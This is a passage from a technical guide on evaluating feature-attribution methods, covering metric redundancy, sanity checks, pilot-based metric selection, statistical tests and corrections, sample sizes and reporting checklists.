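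A metric can be working correctly when it ranks a meaningless map highly. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and networks use edges, so a central spot or an edge map may be closer to what the model uses than a poor attribution is.

Stassin and colleagues also looked for redundant metrics by correlating the metrics' average scores for the 12 maps. They treated a Kendall's τ above 0.9 as a sign of redundancy, which means that two metrics could order at most three of the 66 pairs of maps differently.

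| Pair of metrics | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness and complexity | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Two randomisation tests | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Sparseness and complexity can therefore replace each other. No two faithfulness metrics were significantly correlated in all three settings. Faithfulness correlation and the single-feature correlation agreed fairly well on ImageNet (0.82 and 0.73), and single-pixel deletion and patch deletion agreed on CIFAR-10 (0.79). Two metrics can also appear redundant partly because they rank meaningless maps alike, since 30 of the 66 pairs include such a map.

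### What a pass establishes

| Test | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted answers | The metric rewards attributions that find the planted evidence | Whether the model used exactly that evidence |
| Diagnosticity | The metric usually prefers a real explanation to a random one | Whether it can tell two real methods apart |
| MetaQuantus | Scores are steady under small changes and move under large ones | Whether the scores measure faithfulness |
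| Meaningless maps | The metric doesn't reward scattered pixels, edges or the image centre | Whether it ranks the real methods correctly |

Passing some of these tests can mean little. Sparseness is computed without running the model, yet it had a higher MC than faithfulness correlation and would probably do well on diagnosticity with random opponents. Only a test with a planted answer or a shuffled opponent would reveal the problem.

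When a metric passes a test on one dataset, that is at best moderate evidence that it will pass on another. Diagnosticity was fairly stable across datasets, but with the convolutional network, the score for comprehensiveness still ranged from 71% on SST to 82% on AG News. The results for meaningless maps carried over least well. Yang and Kim concede that success on BAM doesn't guarantee correct attributions on real photographs, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. This seems reasonable for an attribution method like guided backpropagation, which outlined the dog regardless of what the model had learned.

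Whether a metric that fails on one dataset will also fail on others depends on the cause of the failure. Sparseness does not take the model into account on any dataset, so it fails on all of them. Pointing Game probably fails on ImageNet because the objects are large, so it may work on a dataset with small ones, such as scans with small lesions.

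## Running and reporting a comparison on one's own data

Because published rankings may not hold for another model or dataset, an evaluator has to repeat the comparison on the data at hand. Gevaert and colleagues propose a procedure for this. With some additions for problems that other studies have found, the steps are:

1. Write down the question, including the model, the output to explain and the inputs that matter. "Which method best finds the pixels whose removal lowers the score of the predicted class, on photographs the network classifies correctly?" is specific enough to determine the metric. A developer who wants to debug errors needs misclassified photographs instead.
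2. Choose a reference method. Random numbers are the minimum, smoothed if the real heatmaps are coarse. If the aim is to replace a method already in use, that method is the natural reference.
3. Choose two removal rules with different weaknesses before looking at any scores.
4. Score all the methods on a small pilot sample.
5. Drop metrics that turn out to be mostly noise, mostly ties or duplicates of each other.
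6. On fresh samples, test each method against the reference.
7. Compare the few best methods directly with each other.
8. Break the results down by class and by the model's confidence.
9. Report the settings and the results for every metric, including the dropped ones.

### The ImageNet pilot

Gevaert and colleagues tried their procedure on ImageNet. They assumed no prior knowledge, so they used random numbers as the reference and ran every metric with every removal rule on 64 images. They then discarded versions with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.3. Versions of one metric that differed only in the replacement value were highly correlated, so the team kept the one with the highest alpha. Deletion and IROF were also strongly correlated, and the team kept IROF because removing whole segments suits large images.

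In the 2022 preprint, Gevaert and colleagues compared each method with the random reference using Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. DeepSHAP and Grad-CAM did well. KernelSHAP and LIME performed comparably but took much more computation. Grad-CAM scored better than DeepSHAP on most metrics, but DeepSHAP scored much better on IROF and on Minimal Subset, which counts how many top pixels must be removed before the predicted class changes.

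The 2024 journal version uses different tests but reaches a similar conclusion. Gevaert and colleagues first dropped the methods that failed the random-weights check, then scored the rest on 256 images. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP mostly didn't differ significantly, so they kept Grad-CAM, which needs less computation, and compared it with DeepSHAP, which had outperformed DeepLIFT. DeepSHAP again scored better on some metrics and Grad-CAM on others. The researchers suggest showing both heatmaps, or only Grad-CAM if computation is limited.

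The written question is a better guide than the number of metrics favoring each method, because that number depends on which versions of the metrics were kept after the pilot. If the question is about which regions the network depends on, IROF is the closest metric, and DeepSHAP scores better on it even though DeepSHAP assigns values pixel by pixel.

The methods may also disagree partly because they measure different quantities. Before reporting a real disagreement, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and share a reference, and then measuring each method's approximation error. DeepSHAP and Grad-CAM fail this check because DeepSHAP compares pixels with reference images, while Grad-CAM weights coarse feature maps.

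### What a pilot can filter

A cutoff of 0.3 for alpha removes some useful metrics. With two methods, an alpha of 0.3 means that one method scores better on about 77% of the images, so a metric that favors one method on 75% of them would be removed. The cutoff also keeps metrics that don't use the model, such as sparseness, if some methods always produce more concentrated heatmaps than others. It is safer to rescore the pilot images, drop metrics whose results change from run to run, and keep the metric that fits the question even if its alpha is low.

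Choosing the removal rule by its alpha is risky for the same reason. The most consistent rule may always favour methods with a matching reference. Two versions with highly correlated scores can still rank the methods differently, so the evaluator should compare their rankings before dropping one.

A pilot run is a good way to find ties, where a metric gives different attributions the same score. When Gevaert and colleagues tested four tabular datasets, the Minimal Subset metrics gave much weaker results on the two datasets with only two classes. They suggest this is likely because a row with all its features removed has an even chance of getting the same prediction as the original, so removing features may never change the class, whatever the attribution.

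The cutoff for the random-weights check also depends on the data. Gevaert and colleagues counted a method as failing if its rank correlation exceeded 0.05 in the ImageNet example, but used a cutoff of 0.2 in their main experiments. When two attributions are unrelated, their correlation on one input has a standard deviation of about 0.28 for 14 columns and 0.14 for a Grad-CAM map of 7 × 7 cells. Averaging the signed correlations over many inputs before applying a cutoff prevents methods from failing by chance.

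The final comparison should exclude the images used to select the metrics. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the evaluator tries 30 versions of a metric on 64 images. If the 30 results are independent, one method will typically win on about 64% of the images under the most lopsided version. If the evaluator then keeps that version and reports its result on the same images, a chance difference will look like a real one.

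*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) shows how to divide the data. It uses one part of a set of film reviews for training and calibration, a second for selecting features, and a third only for scoring the attributions.

### Ten differences, two winners

The mean difference and the share of wins can favour different methods when a few differences are large. Suppose the first method scores 0.01 better than the second on nine images and 0.50 worse on the tenth. The mean difference is (9 × 0.01 − 0.50)/10 = −0.041, which favours the second method. But the first method wins on 90% of the images. This share is called the CLES, or the probability of superiority in the journal version.

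| Question | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which method will probably score better on the next sample? | CLES | First method, 90% |
| Which method has the better average over the dataset? | Mean difference | Second method, by 0.041 |
| How large is a typical difference? | Median difference | 0.01 |
| How badly can the first method lose? | Largest losses | 0.50 |

Someone who will use the method on many inputs, where one very poor explanation could do serious damage, should use the mean and look closely at the tenth image. Someone who only needs the method that usually gives the better explanation can use the CLES. If ties are common, wins, losses and ties are worth reporting separately.

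The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the absolute differences from smallest to largest and adds up the ranks for each direction. Here the nine small differences are tied for ranks 1 to 9, so each gets the average, 5, and the large one gets 10. The first method's total is 45 and the second's is 10. If the direction of each difference were random, a split at least this uneven would occur in 94 of the 1,024 possible patterns, so p = 0.09. A paired t-test, which tests the mean difference, gives p = 0.44.

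Collecting more data doesn't make the two tests agree. With 100 images in the same proportions, the Wilcoxon test favours the first method with p below 10⁻⁸, while the t-test favours the second with p = 0.009. The Wilcoxon test assumes that the pairs are independent and the differences symmetric (*Unveiling Statistical Significance of Online Regression over Multiple Datasets*, 2025). These differences are far from symmetric, so the test's result doesn't apply to the mean.

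The choice between the Wilcoxon test and a t-test should depend mainly on whether the question is about the mean. The preprint recommends the Wilcoxon test because metric scores may not follow a normal distribution. But with hundreds of samples, a t-test is usually reliable even if they don't, unless a few extreme values dominate.

Neither test can detect a biased comparison. Xie and Al-Moubayed computed SHAP values for internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small and compared them with the effect of switching each feature off. On all 100 test sentences, values computed for each sentence tracked the size of the effects better than values averaged over many sentences (p below 10⁻¹⁷). But many features that ranked high on average were inactive in a given sentence, so switching them off did nothing. When the researchers included only active features, the sentence-specific values were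 better on only 42% of the sentences for one classifier and 27% for the other.

### How many samples and how many repeats

The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant result at the 5% level from wins and losses alone, an evaluator needs about 190 samples if the better method wins on 60% of them, 780 if it wins on 55%, and 4,900 if it wins on 52%. If it takes thousands of samples to separate two methods, the one that takes less compute is usually good enough.

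Reporting results by class takes more images. With 256 images spread evenly over ten classes, the 95% margin of error for a CLES near 50% is about 6 percentage points overall but 19 points within a class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a sample of 256 images leaves most of them out. An evaluator can instead define a few broad groups in advance, such as animals and vehicles, and sample equally from each.

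When a metric uses random perturbations, the evaluator has to divide the computation between scoring more samples and scoring each sample more times. Suppose the true difference between two methods averages 0.1 across images, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each random scoring adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Use of 1,000 scorings | Standard error of the mean difference | Expected CLES |
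|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images, scored once | 0.007 | 67% |
| 100 images, scored ten times | 0.012 | 80% |
| No noise | | 84% |

More images make the mean more precise, but noise pulls the CLES towards 50%, and only repeating the measurement on each image corrects this. The repeats for each image must be averaged before the test, because treating them as 1,000 independent samples would make the result look far more certain than it is. Using the same random perturbations for every method also removes some of the noise from the differences between methods.

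### Correcting for many tests

Comparing 14 methods with a random reference on ten metrics takes 140 tests. If no method were better than random, about seven of the tests would still be significant at the 5% level. Three common corrections for multiple testing differ in strictness, so they can give different results for the same p-values, such as 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.04.

| Correction | Rule at the 5% level | Significant results |
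|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Compare every p-value with 0.05/4 | 1 |
| Holm | Compare the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stop at the first failure | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest p-value that is at most its rank × 0.05/4, and accept it and all smaller ones | 4 |

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections both limit the chance of at least one false finding, and Holm is always at least as good at detecting real differences. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones, which suits a first screening of many methods. The journal version applies Bonferroni separately to each metric at the 1% level, so with ten independent metrics the overall chance of at least one false finding is still almost 10%.

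The number of significant results can also mislead. Xie and Al-Moubayed report that four of eight tests on their linear classifier remained significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. But three of the four methods they tested give identical attributions on a linear model, so only four of the tests were distinct, and two of those remained significant.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) is a good example of how to report a comparison. It gives a 95% interval for every score, based on 10,000 random resamples of the test images, with the same resamples for all methods. It tests each method against the best one on each metric and applies Holm's correction. It describes differences that are not significant as "comparable", which is reasonable only if the intervals are narrow. Two of its metrics use just 200 images, so a difference that matters in practice could go undetected.

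### Claims about more than one dataset

A claim that a method is better on photographs in general has to be tested across datasets, with each dataset counting as one observation. More images from ImageNet can't support that claim. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, describes the usual approach, which is to compute the mean difference on each dataset and apply the signed-rank test to those means. Pooling 256 images from each of eight datasets would give 2,048 differences and a narrow interval, but the result would hold only for those eight datasets.

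The signed-rank test compares the sizes of the differences, so the differences need a common scale. Raw metric scores don't have one, so the CLES minus 50% works better because it has the same range on every dataset.

Most studies use too few datasets for a strong conclusion. Even if one method beats another on every dataset, the lowest possible p-value is 0.06 with five datasets and 0.008 with eight. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) recommends Wilcoxon tests between all pairs of methods with Holm's correction. With 14 methods, which form 91 pairs, finding any significant difference takes at least 12 datasets, and with exactly 12, one method in a pair must beat the other on all of them.

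Some studies instead average each method's rank over the datasets and test the differences between the averages. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) shows that whether two methods differ significantly can then depend on which other methods are included. Suppose method A beats method B on all ten datasets, and the study includes three more methods. If those three always do worse than both, the average ranks of A and B differ by 1, less than the 1.93 that the usual test requires for significance. If those three always fall between A and B, the average ranks differ by 4 and the result is significant, even though the scores of A and B have not changed. A signed-rank test on A and B alone gives p = 0.002 in both cases.

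### Settings that decide the winner

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) shows how someone could choose metric settings to make a favoured method win. They searched only settings that other researchers commonly use. In their MNIST example, replacing removed pixels with noise instead of a blur changes which method ranks best and which ranks worst.

| Method | Noise | Blur |
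|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | **19.31** |
| Gradient | **20.23** | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

The proposed remedy is to rank the methods under many settings and average the ranks. This makes it harder to exploit a single setting, but the choice of settings can still change which method comes out ahead. With one noise setting and one blur setting, Gradient has a better average rank than LRP (1.5 versus 2). With one noise setting and three blur settings that all give the same ranking, LRP has the better average (1.5 versus 1.75). An evaluator should therefore fix the list of settings in advance and publish the result for each setting as well as the average.

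*VARSHAP* (2025) briefly reports the settings for its faithfulness metrics, including the number of runs, the size of the removed subsets and the replacement values. It also includes histograms of the scores, which reveal outliers that an average hides. Readers can use such settings to tell when scores from two studies aren't comparable. For example, *VARSHAP* computes max-sensitivity from 10 altered copies of each input, while Gevaert and colleagues used 50, and the maximum tends to rise with the number of copies.

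### The July 2026 checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that any study using feature attributions should report, and stress that the list is a proposal and not an agreed standard. The items that most affect a metric's score are:

- R1 and R2: the model, the output (raw score or probability), what counts as a feature, and whether the attributions are signed, normalised or smoothed.
- R3 and R4: the reference input or distribution, and what it means for a feature to be absent.
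- R7: the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the remaining approximation error.
- R8: the result of at least one check with random weights or shuffled training labels.
- R9: at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric.
- R10: known weaknesses that apply to the data, such as correlated columns.

The other two items cover the path or sampling design (R5) and the axioms that the method satisfies (R6).

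The checklist works well for describing an attribution but gives little guidance on reporting a comparison. One of its two examples reports an insertion score of 0.74 without a random reference, the number of images or the background used for insertion, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good. The other, for a credit-risk model, includes infidelity but no stability metric, so it doesn't meet R9.

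The report should also state how the evaluator selected the samples, what share of the features the metric removed, what replaced them, and how the reference method scored. It should list every metric tried, with the mean difference, the CLES and the results by class.

### Warning signs in a published comparison

| Warning sign | Check that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Only average scores, with narrow intervals | Compute the share of samples on which each method wins |
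| A single removal rule, with no reason given | Repeat the scoring with a rule that has a different weakness |
| No random or edge-detector reference | Score one on the same samples |
| The new method has tuned settings and its rivals have defaults | Tune all the methods on separate samples, then rescore |
| Metrics chosen after a pilot on the same samples | Repeat the comparison on fresh samples |
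| Dozens of tests and a few p-values just below 0.05 | Count all the tests and apply Holm's correction |
| A general claim based on images pooled from several datasets | Compute one difference per dataset and test those |
| A good overall score on data with unequal classes | Compute the score for each class |
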